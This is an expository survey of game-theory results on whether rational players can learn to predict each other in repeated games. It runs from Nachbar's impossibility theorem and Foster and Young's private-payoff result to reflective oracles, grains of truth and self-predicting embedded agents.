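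The players might instead be programs with limited reasoning ability. Each would then have a computable belief and could compute a uniform ε-best response to it, but the belief would have to exclude some computable strategies. If each player considers only strategies that finite automata can carry out, at least one will choose a strategy outside that set, because the set is neutral, and the other may fail to predict it.

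If limited reasoning made neutrality fail, each player might choose a strategy that the other had considered. Nachbar called this an "ironic position", because a theory of rational learning would then work only for players who were not fully rational. However, the players would have to leave out the right strategies, which differ from game to game, and Nachbar saw no reason why limited reasoning should have this effect. A player who can consider a complicated strategy can easily consider the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

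### The evil twin

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized the theorem and restated it as a conflict between three properties of beliefs. Learnability means that each player learns to forecast play whenever both use strategies that the other considers. Consistency means that each player has a near-best response among the strategies that the other considers. CSP (caution, symmetry and pure strategies) is a diversity condition that replaces neutrality. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs have all three properties.

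In the 2003 working-paper version, Nachbar calls the counter-strategy s′ the "evil twin" of s. If a player could learn to predict the evil twin of her own strategy, her strategy would not be optimal. Diversity puts the evil twin among the strategies she considers, and learnability then lets her learn to predict it. Nachbar traces the idea to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who argued in 1985 that a forecaster who allows for a diverse set of random processes will end up with a forecasting rule more complicated than any process in the set.

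The main advance was to cover players who both randomize and settle for a near-best response. The 1997 proof for mixtures needed exact optimality, because a mixture can be nearly optimal even if it occasionally includes a terrible action. The later version therefore compares each mixture with a pure strategy that uses only actions to which the mixture gives more than some fixed probability ξ. If the mixture loses at most ε, none of these actions can lose more than ε/ξ, or else the average loss would exceed ε. Adding up the discounted losses over all rounds gives a total of at most

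ε / ((1 − δ)ξ).

For ε = 0.001, δ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, this is 0.02. So if the mixture were nearly optimal, the pure strategy would be nearly optimal too. But that is impossible once ε is small enough, because the pure strategy has an evil twin.

The later theorem also allows some bad forecasts, as long as the fraction of rounds with accurate forecasts approaches 1. Nachbar acknowledges that his diversity condition ignores payoffs. He thinks a convincing account of how players form beliefs would include payoffs, and that a prudent player might then have good reason to violate the condition.

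### Norman's reply

Norman's objection in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) depends on the players' payoffs. Suppose both players get 2 if the first plays heads and the second plays tails, 1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if their choices match. If the first player always plays heads, her evil twin also always plays heads. Both then get nothing forever, so the twin harms himself as much as he harms her. Two players who optimized and learned to predict each other would never keep playing this way, and Norman sees no reason to require that a player be able to learn such play.

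Nachbar therefore replaces learnability with a weaker requirement, that players learn to predict the play produced by their own near-best responses. He proves that if the strategies under consideration include such a pair of near-best responses, and the players learn to predict the resulting play, then play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

In Matching Pennies, the counter-strategy wins every round for the player who uses it. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius", and a player can't dismiss him as irrational. Norman proves that, for sufficiently impatient players, the conflict remains in games where a player's minmax payoff is higher than any pure action can give her when the opponent best-responds and breaks ties against her. Matching Pennies meets this condition, because either action gets her −1 and her minmax payoff is 0. The Battle of the Sexes doesn't meet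 it, because the opponent's best response to *a* is also *a*, which gives her 2, and her minmax payoff is two thirds.

| Repeated game | Does Nachbar's impossibility result apply? | Does Norman's apply, if players are impatient? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | Yes | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Yes | Yes |
| Battle of the Sexes | Yes | No |
| Donation game | No | No |

Norman also gives examples in which learning succeeds. In one, both players want their choices to match, and each knows that the other's strategy depends on at most the last κ rounds. Each starts with a uniform belief over all such strategies. If κ is large enough, these strategies include near-best responses that eventually settle on matching. The players randomize after any round in which their choices differ. If they toss fair coins, the chance that they haven't matched after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Once they match,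 they stop randomizing and keep matching, and each learns to expect it.

The players might respond badly if their choices never matched, but that has probability zero, so it doesn't affect the result. They need to know a limit on each other's memory, because otherwise a strategy that had looked familiar for a million rounds could still do something new.

Norman takes another example from Alvaro Sandroni, in which the game has one outcome that both players prefer to all others. Each player starts out expecting strict reciprocity from the other. With suitable discount factors and beliefs of this kind, both find it best to cooperate from the first round, and each becomes confident that the other will continue.

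These examples show that beliefs about a diverse set of strategies can be compatible with successful learning, but not that every pair of optimizing players will succeed. Norman's theorem requires the players to use particular near-best responses, and a player may have several to choose from. In Nachbar's version of the matching game, the players who swapped sides forever were also optimizing, although they held different beliefs.

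Norman accepts that equilibria in which players must randomize remain a problem. If every near-best response under consideration gives positive probability to every action after every history, any course of play could occur, including play against an evil twin. Requiring players to predict only play that could result from optimization then excludes no course of play, and Norman shows that Nachbar's impossibility result holds again, however patient the players are.

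## Rational players with private payoffs

Nachbar's theorem depends on a condition about which strategies the players consider. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, dropped that condition and still found a conflict between predicting and optimizing. Their players may hold any beliefs, use any learning rule and look as far ahead as they like. They can calculate without limit, so the result doesn't depend on what programs can compute. The conflict arises because neither player knows the other's exact payoffs.

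In their example, two people play Matching Pennies once a day. The second player buys the first an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the pennies differ, the first player buys the second either a Coke or a bag of chips. Each player's tastes stay the same from day to day, but the other player never learns them directly.

### The disturbed game

The formal model starts with an ordinary game and adds a small random disturbance to each player's payoff for each combination of actions. The disturbances are independent draws from one continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. Chance fixes them once, before the first round, and they never change. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs. In Matching Pennies, the first player's payoffs become:

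| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays heads | 1 + ω₁₁ | −1 + ω₁₂ |
| First plays tails | −1 + ω₂₁ | 1 + ω₂₂ |

The second player's payoffs have four disturbances of their own.

After every history, a rational player follows a plan that maximizes her discounted payoff given her forecasts. The forecasts may depend on the history of play and on the distribution of disturbances, but not on the disturbances themselves.

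A player's error in a round is the difference between the probabilities she forecasts and those the opponent uses, given his private payoffs. She learns to predict if her average squared error approaches zero. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls this the weak sense of learning, because it allows occasional bad forecasts. A player whose forecasts were wrong only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would meet the weak standard, because the share of bad forecasts would approach zero (it would be 100 of the first 10,000, for example). She would not meet the strong standard, which requires the error itself to approach zero.

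Foster and Young's theorem rules out even the weak sense. It makes three assumptions:

- The undisturbed game is a finite, two-player, zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability.
- Both players are perfectly rational, with any discount factors below 1.
- Each player updates her forecasts by a rule based only on observed actions.

If λ is small enough, then for all draws of the payoffs except a set with probability zero, the probability is 1 that at least one player never learns to predict and that the players' behaviour doesn't settle close to a Nash equilibrium.

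The theorem doesn't apply to the donation game, where small disturbances leave defection dominant. But normally distributed disturbances have no upper or lower limit, so they could turn even the donation game into something like Matching Pennies. Foster and Young use this to show that, with such disturbances, prediction fails with positive probability in any finite game.

### Why the players don't randomize

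The argument is simplest if the players care only about the current round, a case that James Jordan had analysed in 1993. A rational player randomizes only if both actions are worth exactly the same to her. If p is the first player's forecast that the second will play heads, she is indifferent only when

p = (2 + ω₂₂ − ω₁₂) / (4 + ω₁₁ − ω₂₁ + ω₂₂ − ω₁₂).

Suppose ω₁₁ is 0.03, ω₁₂ is −0.01, ω₂₁ is 0.02 and ω₂₂ is 0.04. Her cutoff is then about 0.505. If she forecasts exactly one half, heads is worth 0.01 to her and tails 0.03, so she plays tails for certain.

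Her forecast has zero probability of exactly equaling the cutoff. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so she has at most that many possible forecasts. The cutoff can be any number in an interval, and the probability that it equals any of those forecasts is zero. The same is true over the whole game, because the finite histories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

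Both players therefore choose a definite side in every round, and one of them loses. The loser chose the better side according to her forecast, so the forecast must have been badly wrong. If λ is 0.1, every cutoff lies between 0.475 and 0.525, so the loser's forecast misses the true probability by at least 0.475. One player could predict well if she won nearly every round, but the other player's forecasts would then be wrong in nearly every round.

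### Patient players

Patient players might reward and punish each other in predictable ways without randomizing. They also compare whole plans instead of single moves, so the cutoff formula no longer applies. Foster and Young's proof handles both problems by assuming that the two players learn to predict each other and deriving a contradiction. For Matching Pennies, the proof has four steps.

1. If both players learn to predict, they eventually reach a history after which both are very likely to forecast accurately for the next m rounds. This holds for any number m.
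2. At that point, neither player expects to gain much. Each can get at least −λ/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round, and their actual payoffs in any round add up to nearly zero. Since their forecasts are accurate, neither can expect more than a small multiple of λ.
3. Both players must therefore randomize in each of the m rounds. If the first player were almost certain to play heads, the second would foresee it, win the round with tails and toss coins from then on. If his discount factor is 0.9 and payoffs are multiplied by 1 − δ, this plan is worth about 0.1, which is more than step 2 allows when λ is small enough.
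4. A player who randomizes throughout must be indifferent between playing heads for all m rounds and playing tails for all m rounds. If m is large enough, raising both of her payoffs for heads by the same amount makes heads strictly better. At most one such amount can make her exactly indifferent, and a continuous distribution gives it probability zero.

So accurate forecasts would require the players to randomize, but their private payoffs prevent this. They can't stay close to an equilibrium either, because when λ is small, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game requires both players to randomize in every round.

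### Harsanyi's purification

Harsanyi had earlier used the same kind of disturbance to defend mixed equilibria, in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). In his account, now called purification, each player chooses a definite action based on her private payoffs, without having to randomize, and the choice looks random to an opponent who doesn't know those payoffs. Almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of such equilibria as the disturbances shrink to zero, as Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* explains.

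Suppose the players play one round of disturbed Matching Pennies, and each expects the other to play heads with probability one half. The first player then plays heads if ω₁₁ + ω₁₂ is greater than ω₂₁ + ω₂₂. All four disturbances come from the same distribution, so this happens in half of all draws. The same is true of the second player, so a forecast of one half is correct for a player who doesn't know the other's payoffs.

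In Foster and Young's model, the payoffs stay the same from round to round. If both players kept forecasting a probability of one half, the first player in the earlier example would play tails every day. The second would soon notice and react, and she would then have to predict his new behaviour. New disturbances to the payoffs in every round would remove this problem, because players could learn nothing about each other's current payoffs from past play.

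Knowing how every possible opponent would behave is not enough for a player to predict the one she faces. Suppose she has this knowledge and correctly updates the probabilities of her opponent's possible payoffs after each round. Jordan showed that the resulting beliefs converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Her forecasts are then right on average across the opponents who could have produced the same history, but Foster and Young's theorem implies that for almost every individual opponent they are not close to correct.

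By the theorem's standard, a forecast of one half is a large error if the opponent's private payoffs make him certain to play tails, even if nothing in his past play could have revealed this. Calibration is a less demanding standard because it compares forecasts only with how often events happen.

### Players who almost optimize

Young points out that the theorem can fail if the possible payoffs form a finite or countable set, because players can then allow for each possibility. It can also fail if players optimize only approximately. He considers it realistic that players don't know an opponent's payoffs, but finds little evidence that people optimize exactly, so he prefers to relax the optimization assumption.

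A smoothed best response usually favours the better action but gives every action some probability. For example, a player might choose each action with probability proportional to e^(10u), where u is the action's expected payoff. The first player in the earlier example, who expects 0.01 from heads and 0.03 from tails, would then play tails with probability 0.55 instead of 1. This lowers her average payoff by only 0.009 per round, and an opponent who forecasts one half is now nearly right.

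Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, described players who almost optimize and treat their beliefs as hypotheses to test. In Young's simplified version, each player follows these steps:

1. Pick at random a hypothesis about the probabilities with which the opponent chooses his actions.
2. Play a smoothed best response to it.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
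4. During a test, record the opponent's actions for s rounds. If their frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a small tolerance, return to step 1. Otherwise, keep the hypothesis.

The players eventually happen to pick hypotheses that are close to an equilibrium. Each player's behaviour then matches the others' hypotheses, so the hypotheses usually pass their tests and the players stay there for a long time. Long tests are important because a correct hypothesis can fail by chance. If an opponent plays heads half the time and the tolerance is 0.1, a test of 100 rounds wrongly rejects the correct hypothesis about 3.5 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 rounds wrongly rejects it less than once in a billion times.

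For any finite game and any ε above zero, suitable settings produce an ε-equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all rounds. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The players need no prior knowledge of each other's strategies or payoffs. *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) develops a version in which players also explore at random, more often when their payoffs are low. This version converges to a set of approximate equilibria and favours some of them over others.

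Players can approach equilibrium without forecasting. In regret testing, a player picks a random mixture of actions and uses it for many rounds. If a single action would have earned noticeably more, she picks a new mixture at random. Otherwise, she keeps the old one. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, showed that rules like this come arbitrarily close to equilibrium behaviour in any finite two-player game, although they use neither the opponent's actions nor his payoffs.

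### The limits of uncoupled rules

A learning rule is uncoupled if it doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rules are guaranteed to lead players to a Nash equilibrium, even when the game has only one. In the single-round equilibrium of Disturbed Matching Pennies, for example, the first player must play heads with exactly the probability that makes the second player indifferent between heads and tails. That probability depends on the second player's payoffs, which the first player's rule can't use.

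This is compatible with the success of hypothesis testing because, as Schipper (2015) notes in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, the 2003 result concerns deterministic rules, while hypothesis-testing players search at random. But Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, showed that randomness alone isn't enough. No uncoupled rules that depend only on the last s rounds of play, for some fixed s, make behaviour converge with probability 1 to an equilibrium, or even to a close approximation, in every game, even if the rules may randomize. Hypothesis testing avoids this limit because each player also remembers her current hypothesis.

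Schipper asked why a player would keep to a rule of this kind. In his example, Rowena knows that Colin follows an uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in every game. The real payoffs are as follows, with hers first.

| | Colin plays left | Colin plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena plays bottom | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

The only equilibrium is top and right, where Rowena gets 13. But suppose she behaves as if bottom earned her 17 against left and 14 against right. In that game the only equilibrium is bottom and left. Colin can't use his rule to tell the two games apart because his payoffs are the same in both. Play therefore converges to bottom and left, where her actual payoff is 15.

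Schipper concludes that if uncoupled rules lead to equilibrium in all finite games, the rules are not themselves in equilibrium, because some player gains by making the other learn something false. Rules that meet both conditions exist for some narrower classes of games, including those like the donation game, where each player can find her best action without considering the other.

### Partners who adapt

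Learning can also fail when the players have a common goal. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) studies a repeated game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Alice doesn't know Bob's strategy. She wants her long-run average payoff to be at least as high as if she had played the best single action from the start.

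She can't guarantee this if Bob might punish one early mistake forever, so Loftin and Oliehoek assume that he is forgiving, meaning that if Alice settles on an action permanently, her long-run average payoff depends only on that action. A forgiving partner may still be slow to adapt. If Bob uses fictitious play and Alice changes her action after 1,000 rounds, he takes about 1,000 more rounds to follow her.

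Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learning algorithm Alice might use, Bob has a forgiving strategy that prevents her from reaching her target. The strategy depends on whether her algorithm ever settles on an action.

- **Alice always settles.** Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches her only when she repeats the action she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps playing at random. With ten actions, always playing that action would have earned her an average of 1, but she gets at most about 0.2.
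- **Alice never stops switching.** Whenever she takes up an action, Bob works out how long she is likely to keep it. He plays at random for that long and starts matching her only if she stays longer. Any action would have earned her 1 if she had kept to it, but with ten actions she averages about 0.1.

Even if an algorithm settles in some runs but not in others, Bob can keep Alice's average below that of the best single action by almost ½((N − 2)/N)², which is 0.32 with ten actions and approaches one half as N grows.

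Like the contrarian, Bob's strategy uses the algorithm it defeats. If Alice never stops switching, Bob can be a program that simulates her algorithm until a switch is almost certain. If she might stop, the simulation may never reach that point, so his strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program can always meet Alice's target when every forgiving partner is also a program.

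Bob has no good reason to behave this way, because he shares Alice's goal and loses whenever they fail to match. Norman made a similar objection to evil twins who harm themselves. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners who adapt rationally, such as a Bob who uses the simplest best response to his beliefs about Alice. They leave the search for an algorithm that reliably cooperates with such partners to future work.

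## Reflective oracles

The contrarian defeats any program that tries to predict its move, and a halting oracle doesn't help the predictor if the contrarian can use it too. Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction with a different hypothetical device, the reflective oracle. It answers questions about probabilities and may answer at random when any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Programs that consult the same reflective oracle can correctly predict the probabilities of each other's choices and still act on those predictions.

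### What the oracle answers

The programs in this setting can toss coins and consult the oracle, so the same program may play heads on one run and tails on another. Each question to the oracle is whether a given program T plays heads on a given input with probability greater than a given fraction p. If T always makes a move, the oracle follows three rules.

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
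- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

The machine T can also query the oracle, even about T itself. When the oracle answers at random, it draws a new answer for each query, so Bob can't learn which answer Alice got by repeating her question.

Suppose a contrarian C obtains its own text and asks the oracle whether C plays heads with probability greater than one half. C plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then C plays heads with probability 1 − r.

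- If r is below one half, C plays heads more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes r equal to 1.
- If r is above one half, C plays heads less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes r equal to 0.
- If r is exactly one half, C plays heads exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. Every reflective oracle therefore answers yes to C's question with probability 0.5, and C plays heads with probability 0.5. Changing the threshold doesn't make the oracle inconsistent. If C asks about 0.9 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.1, and C plays heads with probability 0.9.

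Another program can find C's probability by asking the oracle about one half, then about one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten questions narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. If a question uses the exact probability, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to it. The search never runs C, so it avoids a regress of simulations.

Scriven's contrarian could falsify every published percentage by switching suddenly from heads to tails when the forecast passed 50 percent. C can't do this, because it can't determine with a finite number of questions whether its probability is exactly one half or very slightly more. The forecast of one half is correct, but nobody can tell from it which side C will play.

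### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof extends the fixed-point argument for public forecasts. When an agent reacts suddenly, as Scriven's contrarian does, the graph of outcome against forecast jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal. Letting the oracle answer randomly when the forecast is exactly one half fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal.

Fallenstein and colleagues do this for all programs at once. They consider a table that lists, for each program T (counting its input and current memory contents as part of T), a supposed probability v(T) that T plays heads. The table also lists, for each question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. An update revises the whole table using two rules.

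1. The probability of yes for a question about T and p becomes 1 if v(T) is greater than p, and 0 if v(T) is less than p. If they are equal, it can become any number from 0 to 1.
2. The value v(T) is recalculated from T's next step. If T plays heads, it becomes 1, and if T plays tails, it becomes 0. After an ordinary step, T takes the value of the program in its new state. If T tosses a coin or consults the oracle, it takes the average value of the possible new states, weighted by their probabilities.

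A table describes a reflective oracle if an update can leave it unchanged. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a table exists, whereas Brouwer's doesn't apply because the first rule sometimes allows a range of results. The proof needs Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, because there are infinitely many programs. The theorem requires the permitted results of each update to include every mixture of any two of them. An oracle restricted to fixed answers would fail this condition, because its table could contain only 0 or 1 at equality.

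### Programs that never answer

Suppose a program T plays heads with probability 0.3, plays tails with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can then treat T as if it played heads with any probability from 0.3 to 0.5. If the oracle uses 0.42, it answers yes when asked whether the probability exceeds a smaller fraction and no for a larger one. If a program always runs forever, the oracle can assign it any probability of heads from 0 to 1.

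A reflective oracle assigns a complete set of probabilities to every program, including those that never make a move, so players don't need to exclude any program from their beliefs. Nachbar's players couldn't hold a computable belief about all computable strategies, because no program can list exactly the strategy programs that always make a move.

The oracle doesn't reveal which programs halt, since a program with a value of 0.42 could be one that always plays or one that never does. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle it might be given.

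### Players who consult the oracle

A player can use the oracle to choose her best action. Scale her payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(heads) and u(tails) be her expected payoffs from the two sides. She writes a program E that plays heads with probability

(1 + u(heads) − u(tails)) / 2.

The probability that E plays heads is greater than one half exactly when heads is better for the player. She asks the oracle whether it is greater than one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes. If the two sides are equally good, the answer may be random, but she loses nothing by following it.

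In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let the first player play heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The first player's E then plays heads with probability q, and the second player's with probability 1 − p. If p were above one half, the second player would always play tails, so the first would too, and p would be 0. If p were below one half, the second would always play heads, so the first would too, and p would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so p must be one half. Then q must also be one half, because any other value of q would make p equal to 0 or 1.

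Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Van Damme had pointed out that a player who expects the same payoff from each action has no positive reason to mix them in the right proportions. The oracle's answers deal with this problem by setting the proportions. In the donation game, both players defect because each compares her actions while holding the other player's behaviour fixed.

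In the reverse direction, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give consistent answers to a finite set of questions about programs. These programs may consult the oracle only about each other, and only a limited number of times. For the contrarian's single question, the game has three players. The first chooses the oracle's answer, the second copies the first player's probabilities, and the third plays a version of Matching Pennies against the second that makes any inaccurate copy unstable.

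### Beliefs that include their own best responses

Nachbar's players ended up using strategies that their opponents had left out. Kalai and Lehrer found a small set of strategies that avoids this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, then defects from then on. One of them never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, one of them is a best response. But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, can put the best response outside the set.

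They proposed a far larger set based on reflective oracles. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains proofs of the results for several players. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended and corrected this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). Their set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. It has three important properties.

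**It contains every computable strategy**, because a program doesn't have to consult the oracle.

The set of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle includes a belief about the whole set. To form this belief, a theorist can number the programs and give each a positive probability. After any history of play, a program with the oracle can calculate the belief's forecast of the opponent's next move to any accuracy. It can also play each action with its forecast probability, so the belief is itself a strategy in the set. The belief contains a grain of truth whichever of these strategies the opponent uses.

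**It contains a best response to that belief.** A program can estimate the payoff from each action by looking far enough ahead, since discounting makes later rounds unimportant. Estimates alone can't settle a tie, but a program with the oracle can use it to compare the actions, as the players in Matching Pennies did.

Players who hold this belief and choose these best responses therefore meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any repeated game with computable payoffs, and for any ε above zero, play will with probability 1 eventually come to resemble an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, each player needs only to know her own payoffs and see the others' actions. In Matching Pennies, if the discount factor is close to 0, both players end up choosing heads and tails with roughly equal probability.

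### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

The set violates one part of Nachbar's neutrality condition, which requires that if a randomizing strategy is in the set, so is some pure strategy that it might follow. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy D for which the set contains no such pure strategy. The programs that can consult the oracle can be numbered T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round n, D queries the oracle on whether Tₙ would play heads after the same history with probability greater than one half. It plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If Tₙ is deterministic, D always plays the other side in round n, so D can never follow Tₙ throughout the game.

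D works similarly to the strategy used to show that no program can list every computable strategy, except that D is on its own list, while that strategy can't be on the list it contradicts. In the round with its own number, D makes the contrarian's query about itself, so it plays each side with probability one half.

Each deterministic strategy in the set still has an evil twin in the set, so in Matching Pennies none of them is a best response to a player's belief. Her best responses in the set must therefore randomize, although she also has deterministic best responses outside it.

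Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it disturbs the payoffs by amounts that can be any real number in an interval. There are only countably many programs, so the computable payoffs have probability zero under such a distribution. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can make the players exactly indifferent between heads and tails. A player's belief includes programs that sometimes run forever, and the values the oracle assigns to those programs can shift her forecast until she is indifferent.

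This answer is logically sufficient, but it depends on the distinction between computable and uncomputable payoffs. No measurement of a player's tastes could show which kind she has, because every real number has computable numbers arbitrarily close to it.

### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but would win them all by always playing heads. The second would win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads.

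Both players can still be choosing best responses to their beliefs. Suppose each gives some probability to every possibility, including the truth, but is nearly certain that any departure from the current pattern will bring a payoff of 0 forever. Neither player then departs from it, so neither learns that this belief is false. Each correctly predicts the results of the current pattern, but they never approach an equilibrium.

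Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this by making players experiment. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, a player repeats three steps.

1. Draw one hypothesis about her whole situation, including any opponents, according to the probabilities she currently gives the hypotheses.
2. Play the best strategy for that hypothesis for a number of rounds.
3. Update the probabilities using what happened.

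She follows each hypothesis until the remaining payoffs make up only a small fraction of the discounted total. If the discount factor is 0.9, for example, 44 rounds cover 99 percent of the total. The fraction shrinks toward zero as the game goes on, so she follows later hypotheses for longer.

If a player assigns the imaginary threat a probability of 99 percent, she draws some other hypothesis about one time in a hundred. Eventually one of these leads her to break the pattern, and she sees that nothing terrible happens.

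Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over everything a program with the oracle can describe, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. This holds for any computable game and any ε above zero. The game doesn't have to repeat, and the players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents.

However, an ε-best response is measured from the current position, so the theorem can hold even after an experiment has permanently lowered a player's payoff. Suppose the opponent in the donation game cooperates until the player first defects, and then defects forever. If the player defects once as an experiment, her best response from then on is to defect, which earns her 0 per round. She satisfies the theorem, although she could have kept earning 2 per round by cooperating. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the players may also never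 learn how others would react to moves that nobody makes.

### Guesses that converge

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, a contrarian could use it to find how likely the oracle was to answer yes to a question about the contrarian, then reliably do the opposite. But Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues extended this to games with more than two actions. The strategies in their convergence theorem for unknown games are therefore limit-computable too.

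The program in the 2016 proof searches for a consistent table of answers. It numbers all possible questions and works in stages.

1. At stage k, it assigns a probability of yes to each of the first k questions, using multiples of 1/2ᵏ. Each new table must stay close to the previous one.
2. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether what they have done so far contradicts the table.
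3. If the table passes, the program moves on to stage k + 1. If no table at this stage passes, it goes back and changes an earlier one.

Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the program revises each stage only finitely many times. The existence proof shows that some sequence of tables never fails, and the program eventually settles on such a sequence.

An observer can't tell when the early answers have become final. A program that has done nothing for a million steps may play tails at the next one. That could change the program's own entry in the table, and then the entries of every program that queries the oracle about it. Leike and colleagues compare the search to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any point to get a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to correct if the search has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

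Leike and colleagues hoped that practical methods could be derived from this result. But it establishes convergence without an error bound, so it doesn't show that stopping after a year gives better answers than stopping after a minute. The truncation argument for discounted games is stronger in this respect, because a player can work out in advance how many rounds she needs to consider for any given ε.

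### Who shares the oracle?

All the players in these theorems consult the same oracle. If Alice and Bob had different oracles, Alice's would not be guaranteed to answer correctly about Bob's program, because that program would consult Bob's oracle.

Sharing an oracle also settles which option to choose, which the players might otherwise have to work out themselves. In the Battle of the Sexes, some reflective oracles lead both players to choose *a* and others lead both to choose *b*. If the players had oracles of different kinds, each could expect a match, but their choices would differ. Canning's players avoided this problem by having compatible algorithms from the start, and a shared oracle solves it in a similar way. It doesn't answer Sugden's question about why rational players would begin with one set of beliefs instead of another.

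Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to see how it could be justified for real players. They see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to choose her part of any particular equilibrium. If her opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually played rock, for example, she might naturally play paper. They argue that people's limited computing power must somehow end any mutual recursion, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it ends. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share an oracle.

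Limit-computability is a partial substitute. If the players ran the same search, with the same numbering and order of tables, their guesses would converge to the same oracle. However, they would first have to agree on the search. If one player stopped sooner than another, they might also act on different tables and could not know whether the difference mattered.

### Players who predict themselves

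An agent that can predict programs like itself can also try to predict its own future choices. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy and has consistent beliefs about it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, base a general theory on self-prediction. Their agents are "embedded", meaning that each forms beliefs about a universe that includes itself and predicts its own actions along with everything else.

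Meulemans and colleagues show that agents that predict each other's choices can have a grain of truth with a reflective oracle, but they object to how the oracle treats programs that run forever. It assigns these programs arbitrary values, which become part of every agent's forecasts. They concede that this does little harm in computable environments, where the forecasts still converge to the truth.

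Their alternative is the reflective universal inductor, a single forecasting rule that averages over all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult the rule. Programs that run forever add nothing to the forecast. An agent can ask whether the rule gives the next symbol in a sequence a probability greater than p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a rule exists, but it has two drawbacks that reflective oracles avoid.

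| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What the questions are about | Any program's output | One shared forecast |
| Probability of running forever | Assigned to the possible outputs | Left out |
| Starting beliefs | May differ between agents | The same for all agents |
| Planning | Over an infinite future | A finite number of steps ahead |

The planning limit arises because an agent can consult the inductor only a bounded number of times per action. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two approaches to future work.

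Self-prediction can also change what the agents do. An embedded agent may treat its own action as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Suppose it plays the donation game once and believes that the other player's action will match its own with probability c, whichever action it takes. Cooperating is worth 2c − (1 − c), or 3c − 1, and defecting is worth 3(1 − c), so the agent expects to do better by cooperating when c is above two thirds. If the other player is an exact copy, c is 1, and the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting.

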